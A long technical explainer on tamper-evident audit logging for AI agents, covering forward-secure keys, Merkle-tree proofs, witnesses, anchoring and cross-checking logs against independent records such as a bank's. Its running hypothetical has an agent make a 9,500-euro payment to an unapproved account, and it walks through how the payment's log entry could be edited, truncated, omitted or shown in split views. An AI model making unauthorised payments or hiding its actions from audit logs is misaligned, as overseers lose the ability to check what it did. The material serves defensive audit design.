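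If event 6 arrives right after event 4, then event 5 is missing, unless the client skipped a number deliberately or by mistake. The server can hold event 6 until event 5 arrives. The `prev_hash` in event 6 fixes the content of event 5, so if someone later finds event 5 in a backup, the auditor can check that it is the right one. If event 5 is permanently lost, the server needs a way to record the gap and continue, or the log would stop there. Anyone who wanted to hide event 5 could claim it was lost, so the server should countersign the gap with its own time and not let the client renumber the later events.

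| Signal | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Record before an action with no result | The client announced an action and never reported the outcome | Whether the action took place |
| Missing heartbeat | The client stopped or lost contact, and roughly when | Whether the cause was an accident, and what the agent did meanwhile |
| Gap in the sequence numbers | The client numbered an event that the server never received | An action to which the client never gave a number |

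## Protecting earlier entries when a signing key is stolen

Suppose an intruder breaks into the purchasing agent's client at 10:00:16 and copies its signing key. Two seconds earlier, the client logged e4, the 9,500-euro payment to an unapproved account. If the log exists only on that machine, the intruder can change the amount in e4 to 950 euros and sign it again, or write and sign new versions of all four events. The new signatures are made with the right key, so a verifier cannot tell the new events from the originals.

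A log has forward integrity if someone who steals the current key cannot alter entries written before the theft without being detected. According to Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Bellare and Yee first defined this property for audit logs in a 1997 technical report.

### A key that changes after every event

The usual way to get forward integrity is to replace the key often and erase the old one. The simplest version uses message authentication codes. Before the session, the client and the auditor agree on a secret starting key, A1. For event number *i*, the client then computes:

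```
tag(i)  = MAC(A(i), e(i))
A(i+1)  = H(A(i))
erase A(i)
```

*H* is a one-way hash function. Anyone with A4 can compute A5, but nobody knows a practical way to get A4 from A5.

By 10:00:16, the client has used A1 to A4 for its four events and erased them, so the intruder finds only A5. A false version of e4 needs a tag made with A4. The auditor still has A1, hashes it three times to get A4 and finds that the old tag doesn't match the new amount.

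| What the intruder tries | Does the auditor detect it? |
|---|---|
| Change e4 to 950 euros | Yes. A new tag requires A4. |
| Remove e3 | Yes. e4 is now the third event, and its tag does not match A3. |
| Replace e4 with a session end | Yes. The fourth event needs a tag made with A4. |
| Remove e4 and write nothing more | No. The tags on e1 to e3 are still correct. |
| Add a false approval after e4 | No. The fifth event needs A5, which the intruder has. |

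The protection depends on how often the key changes. In Bellare and Yee's scheme, as Ma and Tsudik describe it, one key covers all the events in a period, and the client ends each period with an entry that gives the number of events. If periods were a minute long, the intruder would have the key for the minute starting at 10:00 and could rewrite all four events in it. If the key changes after every event, at most one event is exposed, and only if the intruder arrives after the client computes that event's tag but before it erases the key.

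The old keys must also be erased everywhere, because an intruder who found a copy of A1 in a nightly backup or a machine snapshot could compute every later key.

Since these tags are message authentication codes, an auditor who has A1 can also forge the log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that an auditor can verify the log without being able to forge it. With ordinary signatures, a client can generate a new key pair at intervals, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key. The auditor needs only the first public key, and an intruder who steals the current private key cannot use it to sign entries for earlier periods.

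### Schneier and Kelsey's two machines

Schneier and Kelsey built a full protocol around the changing key in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), and a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999. An untrusted machine writes the log and only occasionally contacts a trusted one. One of their examples is an electronic wallet that keeps a log between visits to a bank. They call the machine untrusted because an attacker might take it over, though they don't generally expect that to happen.

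To open a log, the untrusted machine chooses a random starting key, encrypts it for the trusted machine, signs the message and sends it. The trusted machine sends back a confirmation, which goes into the log. If no confirmation arrives before a deadline, the untrusted machine records an abnormal close. This exchange stops an intruder from deleting the whole log and claiming that it never began.

For each event, the untrusted machine then takes four steps:

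1. It derives an encryption key from the current authentication key and the type of event, and encrypts the event.
2. It hashes the encrypted event together with the previous value in the hash chain.
3. It computes a message authentication code over the new chain value.
4. It replaces the authentication key with its hash and erases the old one.

The encryption also prevents an intruder from reading earlier events. The trusted machine can give an auditor the encryption key for a single event. The auditor can then read that event but cannot alter it undetected, because the encryption key does not reveal the authentication key. To close the log, the untrusted machine writes a final entry and erases its last key, which prevents an intruder from adding events afterward.

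Schneier and Kelsey also let an auditor check a log that is still on the untrusted machine. The auditor verifies the hash chain and sends only the last chain value and its authentication code to the trusted machine. They reasoned that a correct code on one chain value in effect authenticates all the earlier events. Ma and Tsudik found that this reasoning fails after a break-in. The intruder changes e4 to 950 euros, recomputes its chain value, and adds a session end with a correct code made with A5. The auditor sends in that last code, and it passes. The code stored with e4 is now wrong, but nobody checks it until the trusted machine receives the whole log and tests every code. Ma and Tsudik call this delayed detection.

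The design is for machines that are often offline. If the connection were fast and reliable, Schneier and Kelsey would send each event to the trusted machine immediately. An agent's client is in the same situation as an offline machine when it loses contact with its log server. If five events from 10:00 wait in a queue until 15:00 and an intruder breaks in at 14:00, the changing key prevents the intruder from editing any of the five undetected.

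### Cutting off the end of the log

If the intruder removes e4 and does nothing else, three valid events remain. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that the trusted machine would detect missing entries at its next contact, but Ma and Tsudik wrote that it would not, unless it had the expected number of events. They disagree partly about what happens after the removal. The intruder cannot continue the log or close it properly, because the next entry needs A4, so a trusted machine that requires a proper close will detect a problem. But the log looks the same as one from a client that crashed at 10:00:10, so the intruder only has to make a crash believable.

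Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to keep one tag for the entire log instead of one per event. The client combines each new authentication code with the total so far:

```
total(4) = H(total(3), MAC(A4, e4))
```

It then erases total(3) and the separate code for e4. At 10:00:16, the intruder finds four events, total(4) and A5. If the intruder deletes e4, the three remaining events no longer match total(4), the only tag on the machine. A log that ends at e3 needs total(3), but the intruder cannot get it by running the hash backwards and cannot recompute it from e1 without A1 to A3.

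An old copy of the log that includes total(3) would undo this protection, so backups need care here as well. An ordinary crash can also cause a false alarm if the client saves e4 but not the new total. When the check fails, the auditor learns that something changed but not which event. Ma and Tsudik therefore considered keeping the individual tags too, which requires an extension to stop an intruder from combining them into a valid tag for a shorter log.

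Another version uses signatures, so that anyone with the public key can check the log. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, signing an event and updating the key took between 5.6 and 30 milliseconds, depending on the signature scheme. Checking a log of 10,000 events took between 21 seconds and five and a half minutes. Those delays are tolerable for an agent that makes a few tool calls a minute, but not for a busy operating system.

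### Sealing in practice

Many Linux machines can keep a log with forward integrity, because journald, the logging component of the widely used systemd software, can seal its files this way. In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues (2023) found several vulnerabilities in how journald did this and attributed them to a gap between the model behind the cryptography and its use in a larger system.

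Public vulnerability records list three problems in systemd version 253. An attacker could change a sealed file so that some views omitted sealed messages (US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*). An attacker could also truncate a sealed file and resume sealing without causing an error in the integrity check (Launchpad, *CVE 2023-31438*). Finally, an attacker could alter past events and still pass the check, which forward integrity should prevent (Debian, *CVE-2023-31439*). All three records note that the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability.

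In a later paper, Dörre and Ottenhues report that the project merged their patches and that journald's sealing now uses their scheme. Debian still lists its systemd packages, including version 262, as vulnerable to the third problem. The entry may just be out of date, but an auditor should not assume that every installed copy is sound.

Speed is the other practical difficulty. Many loggers place each record in a queue and process it a moment later, so an intruder who gains administrator rights quickly enough can change the queue first. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, which records system calls, the requests programs make to Linux to open files, start other programs or send data. For an agent with a command line, such a log would show what its commands did on the machine. The paper calls the delay between a system call and its logging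 the tamper window.

Nitro computes the tag inside the operating system's kernel while handling the system call, then immediately replaces the key. Zhao and colleagues assume that this finishes before an intruder can take control, but they do not report how long it takes. With their settings, a record can then wait in memory for about 1.2 seconds before it leaves the kernel. Because the record already has its tag, an intruder can destroy it but cannot change it unnoticed.

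The Nitro paper reports performance improvements of 10 to 25 times over other loggers in stress tests and 2 to 10 times on everyday workloads such as web browsing. Across seven stress tests, Nitro lost at most 2.2 per cent of the log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier sealing system, lost between 31 and 98 per cent. For an auditor, the losses may matter more than the speed, because a seal cannot reveal that the logger dropped an event before sealing it. Adding the same sealing method to an existing fast logger multiplied its overhead by about 5.8 and its data loss by about 35, so the method alone does not explain Nitro's results.

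Like Ma and Tsudik's scheme, Nitro keeps a running total of its tags, but it also saves encrypted copies of that total from time to time so that an auditor can find the last intact point. KennyLoggings, an older system, stored its tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete recent events and put back an earlier tag. In 20 runs of a simulated attack that cut the log at a random point, Nitro detected the alteration and recovered the unmodified events every time. The researchers saved a tag after every event in that test. If Nitro saved tags less often, the auditor could confirm events only up to the last saved tag.

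A variant called Nitro-R also drops repeated records before sealing. It treats two records as duplicates if the same process makes the same call with the same arguments within a second. That is reasonable for file reads, but in an agent's log it would merge two identical 4,800-euro payments made within a second into one record. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for financial platforms.

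### A separate server and a stolen key

Once a countersigning log server has accepted entry e4, it will not countersign a second version, so the intruder cannot replace e4 unnoticed with the stolen key. This holds even if the client has used the same key for a year and every backup contains a copy.

The changing key works without a connection, but the server can protect only events it has received. If a client uses both, e4 has some protection as soon as the client erases A4, and gains a second, independent protection when the receipt arrives.

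The firm also has to revoke the stolen key by announcing that verifiers should no longer accept it. Verifiers then have to determine which signatures were made before the revocation. Since a thief can write any time into an event, verifiers in Sello, the receipt system Figuera proposes, use the time at which the log added the record. Figuera wrote this rule for the keys of receiving services, but it works equally well for a client's key.

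Suppose the firm discovers the theft and revokes the key at 11:30.

| Event | Time stated by the signer | Time on the server's receipt | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4, the 9,500-euro payment | 10:00:14 | 10:00:14 | Yes |
| False event sent before the revocation | 10:45:00 | 10:45:00 | Yes |
| False approval sent at noon | 10:00:12 | 12:00:00 | No |

The noon approval's stated time is an hour and a half before the revocation, but the receipt shows that it arrived half an hour after it. The genuine e4 remains valid, so the firm does not lose its whole history when it revokes a key. However, Sello's verifiers may keep a copy of the key list for up to 24 hours, so one with an old copy might still accept the noon approval that day.

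The false event from 10:45 passes because it arrived after the theft but before the revocation. Figuera acknowledges this gap. The firm could close it by dating the revocation back to 10:00:16, but that would also invalidate any genuine events the client sent in the meantime. A firm could also abuse this power to disown e4 by claiming that the theft took place at 10:00:10. The server should therefore record when it received the revocation, and an auditor should treat any earlier date as the firm's claim about the theft and check it against other evidence.

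### Events after the theft

From A5 the intruder can compute every later key, and so can forge all events from the fifth onward. Ma and Tsudik note that only help from outside the client's software can change this, such as a remote trusted server or a trusted hardware component that periodically supplies new key material. Publishing the chain head more often, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, reduces how much earlier history an intruder can rewrite, but doesn't stop the intruder from adding false entries.

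All these schemes also assume that the client was honest until the break-in. A firm that controls its client can keep a copy of A1 and recompute every tag at any time, at least until someone else has a copy of the log or its head. It can also have the client record 950 euros in e4 at the moment of payment, and erasing A4 then protects the false amount.

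## Detecting a log server that rewrites its log or shows different versions

A log server that countersigns every event stops the purchasing firm from changing e4, the 9,500-euro payment to an unapproved account, but only if the server is honest. A dishonest server can replace its log and sign the new version. It can also create a split view by showing an auditor one version and a customer another.

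Without the client's key, the server can only hide events, for example by cutting off e4 and e5 or by leaving out the whole session and renumbering the positions. If the firm helps, the two can produce any history. Suppose the agent pays from a customer's bank account, so the customer would notice a log that didn't match the bank statement. The firm signs one version of e4 for 9,500 euros and another for 950, and the server countersigns both with Monday's times. They then give the customer the true version and the auditor the false one.

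An auditor cannot detect this by checking only their own copy of the log. If the agent had really paid 950 euros, an honest server would have produced a log that passes the same checks.

To detect a rewritten log, an auditor needs to compare it with what a reader saw on an earlier day. To detect a server that shows different versions, the auditor needs to compare what different readers saw. If both readers saw the same number of events, comparing their 32-byte chain heads is enough. If one saw six events and the other eight, they also need to check that the longer log begins with the shorter one. With a hash chain, that means hashing every record added in between.

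### A Merkle tree over eight entries

A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. To keep the example small, suppose the server's log starts on Monday morning. Entry 1 registers the client's public key, entries 2 to 6 are e1 to e5, and entries 7 and 8 come from a later session. The payment e4 is entry 5.

The server hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

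```
h1 = H(entry 1)   ...   h8 = H(entry 8)

h12 = H(h1, h2)   h34 = H(h3, h4)   h56 = H(h5, h6)   h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)                 h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)
```

To prove that the tree contains e4, the server sends the entry and three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. The auditor computes the rest:

```
h5    = H(entry 5)
h56   = H(h5, h6)
h5678 = H(h56, h78)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
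```

If the result equals the root that the server signed, this version of e4 is the fifth entry. Changing 9,500 to 950 would change h5, and nobody knows a practical way to find other hashes that lead to the same root. This calculation is called an inclusion proof. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries, so a server can prove that one customer's event is in the log without disclosing anyone else's.

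A consistency proof shows that a later tree only added entries to an earlier one. At 10:00:10, the log had four entries, ending with e3, and its root was h1234. An auditor who kept that root needs only one more hash, h5678, to check the eight-entry tree. If H(h1234, h5678) equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

The proof is slightly longer when the earlier tree is not a complete half of the later one. When the session ended at 10:00:20, the log had six entries. For this case the server sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor computes both roots:

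```
six-entry root   = H(h1234, h56)
eight-entry root = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))
```

Both calculations use h1234 and h56, which together fix the first six entries. If the server had replaced e4 after 10:00:20, h1234 would have a different value in the new tree, and no set of hashes would produce both signed roots.

For a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. With SHA-256, that is 640 bytes. Even the most compact hash chain needs a hash for every later event, or 16 megabytes for an event in the middle of the log. The agent-log formats described earlier would need more, since each `prev_hash` covers a complete record and the verifier needs all the later records. At 500 bytes per record, that is 250 megabytes for the same event.

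*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares proof sizes for a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that the log contains a randomly chosen event, while the paper's prototype returned a proof of 3 kilobytes. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures.

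Consistency proofs are also small. The essay *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) puts the maximum number of hashes at three times the number of levels in the tree. That is about 60 hashes for a million entries, or less than 2 kilobytes.

### What a witness checks

A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's size and root at a given time. For a log without a tree, it contains the chain head instead. A witness is a party independent of the operator and the log server that keeps checkpoints or adds its own signature to them. Before it cosigns a new checkpoint, the witness takes these steps:

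1. It checks the server's signature with a public key that it already has for this log.
2. It checks that the log is at least as large as in the last checkpoint it cosigned.
3. If the size is the same, it checks that the root is the same. If the log has grown, it asks for a consistency proof and checks it.
4. It saves the new checkpoint and then cosigns it.

The witness has to save each checkpoint before cosigning it, or it could lose the checkpoint in a crash and later cosign a conflicting one. It needs to keep only the latest checkpoint for each log. It never reads the events, so it will cosign a log that has recorded a false amount from the start.

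Ordinary readers can run the same check. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes a procedure in which each reader stores the last size and root it saw and accepts a larger log only with a valid consistency proof. This detects a rewrite of anything the reader has already seen, but not a split view that began before the reader's first visit.

### Comparing checkpoints

The auditor and the customer can expose the split view by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover eight entries but have different roots, they are contradictory statements signed with the same key. This proves that the server presented two versions of the log, unless someone else had gained control of the key.

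If the auditor has a checkpoint for six entries and the customer has one for eight, they can ask the server for a consistency proof. A server that has shown them different versions cannot produce a valid proof, though its operator might blame an outage. A customer who has all eight entries can check without the server by computing the root of the first six and comparing it with the auditor's signed root.

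Once the auditor has stored a false checkpoint, every later checkpoint the auditor receives has to extend it. The server must therefore maintain two logs indefinitely and never send a reader the wrong one. It could send the wrong one if the auditor connected through a proxy that also served the customer.

However, someone has to compare the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach have the client pass each new checkpoint to auditors immediately, so that the client can't later help the server change the logged event. The auditors exchange checkpoints among themselves, and at least one of them has to be incorruptible. This suits a network of machines that report to a log server they distrust, but it suits the purchasing agent less well, because the firm owns the client and will not send its checkpoints to anyone if it is planning a split view.

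Cosigning, which comes from a protocol by Syta and colleagues, does not rely on the client. If auditors reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures, the server must show its log to the witnesses to get a checkpoint accepted. Seyedkazemi Ardebili adopts this method for *NovaFabric*, whose witnesses cosign each checkpoint of a customer's log.

### How many dishonest parties a split view needs

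Suppose there are five witnesses, and the auditor and the customer each require three cosignatures. The server then needs one dishonest witness to get enough cosignatures for both a true and a false version of the log. An honest witness cosigns whichever version it sees first and rejects the other, so the server shows the true version to two honest witnesses and the false version to the other two. The dishonest witness cosigns both, which gives each version three cosignatures.

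If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* cosignatures, a split view needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses, because each version needs *k* cosignatures and only dishonest witnesses will sign both. A rewrite is harder if every witness has already cosigned the original. The server then needs *k* dishonest witnesses, because the honest ones will refuse to cosign the replacement.

| Cosignatures required, out of five | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Dishonest witnesses needed for a rewrite | Witnesses that can be offline |
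|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If a checkpoint needs only two of the five witnesses, the server can create a split view by showing each version to a different pair, even if every witness is honest. Requiring all five gives the most protection, but then a power cut at one witness stops new checkpoints.

These numbers apply only if nobody compares the witnesses' records. If the auditor asks all five for their latest checkpoints, one honest witness that saw the true version can expose the false one. This is why one honest auditor is enough in Crosby and Wallach's design, where auditors exchange what they have seen.

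Five witnesses controlled by one company give no more protection than one. Help Net Security makes this point about halo-record, the open-source logging package. Its witness would periodically store the number of records and the chain head, but a vendor that runs its own witness proves nothing to its customers. Brian Kuan, the package's author, intends to fund it by selling a hosted witness service. If vendors pay for that service, the witness will depend on the companies it watches for revenue, as financial auditors do.

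A witness that stores only those two numbers also can't check that entries have only been appended to the log, because a hash chain has no short consistency proof. The auditor has to check this later by computing the head at each recorded count and comparing it with the recorded head. If the firm sent the witness heads from two different histories, at least one would not match the auditor's log.

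### Entries left out of search results

Witnesses don't stop the server from leaving e4 out of an auditor's search results, because an inclusion proof covers only the entries the server returns.

Crosby and Wallach propose adding searchable attributes to the tree. Suppose each entry's label shows whether it is a payment above 5,000 euros. Each hash higher up has the label "yes" if any entry below it does, and the labels are part of what the server hashes. When the auditor asks for all such payments, the server can skip a branch only if its label is "no". The server cannot hide e4 unless it mislabeled the payment when adding it, and an auditor who opened entry 5 would notice the error.

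Without such labels, the auditor can download the whole log and search it locally. Figuera suggests this for Sello, the proposed receipt system, along with submitting each receipt to several independent logs and querying all of them. A dishonest log operator could then hide a receipt only if the operators of all the other logs holding it hid it too.

### Certificate Transparency, Rekor and SCITT

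The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which publishes web certificates in logs that anyone can search. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a certification authority that links the site's name to a public key. If an authority issued a certificate for the bank's name to a criminal, the criminal could impersonate the bank. Publishing certificates makes such mistakes visible.

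*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is the current Certificate Transparency specification. It formally replaces RFC 6962, but its official status is "Experimental". The goal is for browsers to eventually refuse certificates that do not appear in a log. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, by 2019 Google's Chrome browser already checked for a log entry before accepting an "enhanced validation" certificate.

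A certificate log first returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. According to the IETF's draft specification *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen the promise can later request an inclusion proof, and failure to provide one is evidence that the log has malfunctioned. A log server for agents could work the same way, returning a receipt for e4 at once and adding the event to the tree a minute later.

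Certificate Transparency warned about split views and called for readers to exchange checkpoints, but left the method to future work, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes. Certificates are easier to monitor than agent events because they are public and because a bank, for example, has good reason to look for false certificates in its own name. Agent events are usually confidential, so few outsiders can search them.

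Figuera uses Rekor, the public log of the software-signing project Sigstore, as the reference log for Sello. In May 2026, Rekor did not index the field that an owner would search to find an agent's receipts, so Sello's connection to Rekor could find receipts but could not prove that it had found them all. Version 2 of Rekor adds entries in batches, which causes some delay. Figuera measured Sello's speed with a simulated log on one machine, so the delay with the real Rekor is unknown. No services had adopted Sello at the time.

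A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, developed SCITT, the architecture for registering signed statements with an outside service. The group was still active in May 2026. Figuera found that none of the group's own drafts covered the tool calls of AI agents. The agent profiles by Emirdag and Toraman are attempts to fill that gap.

### Places to anchor a chain head

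An operator can also place the head or root somewhere that it can't later change, which is called anchoring. The table compares five places.

| Place | Whom the verifier has to trust | Delay | Cost | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-held copy | The customer, not to lose it or help the firm | Seconds, if sent automatically | Almost none | The customer sees the log's size and the time |
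| Write-once storage | The storage provider | Seconds | Storage fees | The provider sees the head |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and key | Under a second | Low | The authority sees a hash |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator and witnesses | Until the next batch | Low | Everyone can see the entry and its signer |
| Blockchain | The network, to stay available and keep its history | Until the network confirms the entry | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars | Everyone can see the hash, the sending account and the time |

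A customer-held copy of the checkpoint can be as simple as an automatic email after each session. The server should sign the checkpoint, because otherwise the firm could accuse the customer of inventing it. The copy protects the customer against a later rewrite of the log, but it protects the auditor only if the auditor asks for it.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's design supports the versions that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer. Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* gateway returns its current chain head on request, so that the operator can copy it to such storage or to a transparency log. That helps an operator who fears a dishonest administrator, but a dishonest operator can skip the copy, or could store two different heads in two places and give the auditor access to only one.

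A timestamp authority has a similar weakness, because it will stamp conflicting heads without comparing them. *NovaFabric* therefore combines timestamps with its witnessed log, but it still assumes that the log operator, the witnesses and the timestamp authority all behave properly. For split views, the assumption about the operator seems stronger than necessary, since the witnesses are there to catch a dishonest operator.

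A public transparency log may also accept two conflicting heads from one firm, but anyone who searches for entries under the firm's key can then see both. Publishing entries reduces privacy, however. Sello encrypts its receipts, but anyone can see which service signed each one and which receipts belong to the same authorization token. An outsider could therefore count how often an agent uses its bank, even without being able to read the payments.

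Brömme, like Bindschaedler and colleagues, chose a blockchain and put only hashes on it. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain jointly, so no single company can easily rewrite it. Brömme proposes an architecture without testing it, and notes that an anchor proves only that a hash existed by the time the network confirmed it, and that the order of anchors can reflect fees and delays instead of the order of events.

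Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth its cost when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral service. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler for two parties with an agreed auditor. They did not run experiments to compare these options.

Their blockchain design sends the anchors to a contract, a small program on the blockchain. Verifiers still have to agree in advance on the contract's address and the account that writes to it. If a firm anchors two roots for the same batch in one contract, the earlier root counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But the firm could set up two contracts and give one address to the auditor and the other to the customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest publishing the address in a signed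 statement, which helps if everyone reads the same statement.

None of these anchors preserves the log. If the firm loses the file that contains e4, the anchored hash still proves that a log existed, but nobody can recover the payment from the hash.

### The interval between anchors

A firm that controls both the client and the log server can rewrite everything since the last anchor. If it anchors at 10:00 and 11:00, it has almost an hour to change a logged amount from 9,500 euros to 950, and the 11:00 anchor will then protect the false amount.

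More frequent anchors shorten this interval but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

| Events per anchor | Interval at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
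| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The dollar costs are estimates based on the computing work measured in 100 transactions on a test network. They assume particular fees and a price for Ethereum's currency, so real costs could differ a good deal.

The assumption of one event per second also matters, because if the purchasing agent ran one five-event session a day, a batch of 100 events would take twenty days to fill. The firm would do better to anchor at the end of every session, which would cost about a fifth of a cent each time on the cheaper network. Brömme suggests a different compromise, which is to anchor routine events in periodic batches and high-impact events immediately. If the firm's software applied this rule to every payment above 5,000 euros, it would anchor e4 within moments.

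An operator can also widen the interval deliberately. If the firm expects trouble over e4, it can postpone the anchor, blame a network fault and rewrite the log in the meantime. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend monitoring whether anchors arrive regularly. If an anchor promised for 10:10 doesn't appear, an outsider knows when to start asking questions, but not what the firm changed.

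For large payments, the firm could eliminate the interval. Before contacting the bank, the client would wait for the log server's receipt for its record of the intended payment and for enough witnesses to cosign a checkpoint that included the record. By the time the money moved, the firm could no longer remove that record without being caught.

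## Whether the log is complete and true: records kept by a second party

Even if witnesses cosign the log before every payment, it contains only what the client submits. Suppose the purchasing agent's client pays 9,500 euros to the unapproved account and never records e4. The log then contains only the session start, the invoice, the 4,800-euro payment and the session end. The client signs and chains these events, the log server countersigns them, and the witnesses cosign the checkpoint. Every check succeeds because nobody changed the entries after the client wrote them.

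This log has integrity but is not complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their Flight Recorder, which guarantees the integrity of the events it records but does not guarantee that every event reaches it. An auditor needs a record written by someone else to find the missing payment.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that sealing the client's own entries cannot show that the log is complete and true. The proof needs a claim precise enough to test, and "our agent is safe" is too vague. Zhao defines an auditable claim as one that specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the purchasing agent, the claim might be that every payment on 14 September went to an account on that day's list of approved suppliers.

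The auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that a payment broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records cover every payment and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

In Zhao's model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own log and may omit actions, but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.

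Now compare two histories of the session:

```
History 1: agent pays 4,800 only        log: start, invoice, 4,800, end
History 2: agent pays 4,800 and 9,500   log: start, invoice, 4,800, end
```

The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but an auditor who has only the log reads the same bytes in both and has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the auditor can avoid error only by answering "undecidable". Zhao calls this the same-records lemma.

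The lemma also applies when the auditor has independent records that an extra payment would not affect. The mail gateway's log, for example, would be the same in both histories because payments do not pass through the gateway. Signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints don't reveal the omitted payment either, because it changes neither the client's entries nor the checkpoint over them.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the client records that a manager approved a payment, its log could be identical even if no manager had approved it. An independent record of the approval still doesn't settle whether the manager approved this payment if it omits the amount or the account number, since the manager might have approved a different one.

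The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its main premise, that the client can omit a payment without changing any record the auditor reads. Zhao also requires a rule that is never wrong in any possible history, and leaves out the sampling and materiality judgements that financial auditors use. The proof rules out a guarantee that the log is complete, but an auditor could still reasonably judge it probably complete, for instance because the firm has no motive to hide anything.

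Contradicting the claim is easier because one proven violation is enough, even if the rest of the log is missing. If the policy requires approval, the violation is acting without it, so the auditor also needs a complete log from the server that issues approvals. In one of Zhao's examples, a storage migration has destroyed that server's log for the hour in question. No surviving record contains an approval for the email under review, but the verdict is "undecidable" because the lost log may have contained one.

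### How far to trust the second writer

Zhao's assumption that the independent writer is accurate needs the most scrutiny. If the bank wrongly records a 9,500-euro payment, the auditor accuses the firm of making a payment it never made. If the bank leaves out a real one, the auditor may support a false claim.

A bank keeps fairly reliable records of payments, since its own accounts have to balance and customers complain about errors. Other services may keep poorer records. For example, the operator of a small tool server may delete its logs after a week, or record that a call arrived but not whether it succeeded.

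Second parties also vary in how independent they are. Zhao's model treats a mail gateway or permission server run by "other teams" as outside the audited party's control, and in its worked example all the records come from departments of one firm. That is reasonable if the suspect is the team that built the agent, but if the suspect is the firm's management, those departments report to the suspect. On Toraman's scale of signer relationships, they count only as separate roles in one organisation.

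Even an honest and independent bank records only its own transactions. If the agent can also pay through a second bank, the first bank's statement may not include all of the agent's payments. The auditor therefore needs evidence that every payment had to go through a known bank, such as a network that blocks all other routes.

### Comparing the records in both directions

Auditors of company accounts test separately whether recorded transactions happened and whether the books contain every transaction. For the purchasing agent, the auditor checks that each logged payment appears in the bank's record, then that each payment in the bank's record appears in the log. An auditor who did only the first check would confirm the 4,800-euro payment but miss the one that was never logged.

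| Client's log | Bank's record | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 euros to the supplier | The same | The two records agree |
| Nothing | 9,500 euros to ACCT-7731 | The client omitted a payment, or someone else used the account |
| 950 euros | 9,500 euros with the same payment reference | The client recorded a false amount |
| 950 euros | Nothing | The client invented the payment, or the bank refused it or has not yet booked it |

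The comparison is much easier if both records contain the same identifier for each payment, and Zhao recommends logging one with every action. The agent should also have its own credentials at the bank. If it shares an account with the finance department, an unmatched payment could be an employee's.

The next table assumes that the auditor gets the record directly from an honest bank.

| Falsification | Does the comparison expose it? |
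|---|---|
| Editing | Yes, for a payment's amount, recipient or time. No, for the record of the agent reading the invoice. |
| Deletion | Yes, for a payment. |
| Truncation | Yes, if the missing part contains a payment. |
| Rewriting the whole log | Yes, where the new payments differ from the bank's record. |
| Backdating | Yes, for a payment. No, for an approval. |
| Split view | Yes, for any version whose payments differ from the bank's record. |
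| Omission | Yes, for a payment through this bank. |
| Fabrication | Yes, for a payment. No, for an approval. |

An invented approval goes undetected because the manager's decision never reaches the bank. To expose it, the auditor would need a record from the party that received the decision, such as a permission server that the client doesn't control.

### Records that agent software keeps today

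*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check the record of it. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove what it did.

They first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for writing software, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the client. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had an append-only log that the client wrote itself, one of which included a checksum that the client also computed.

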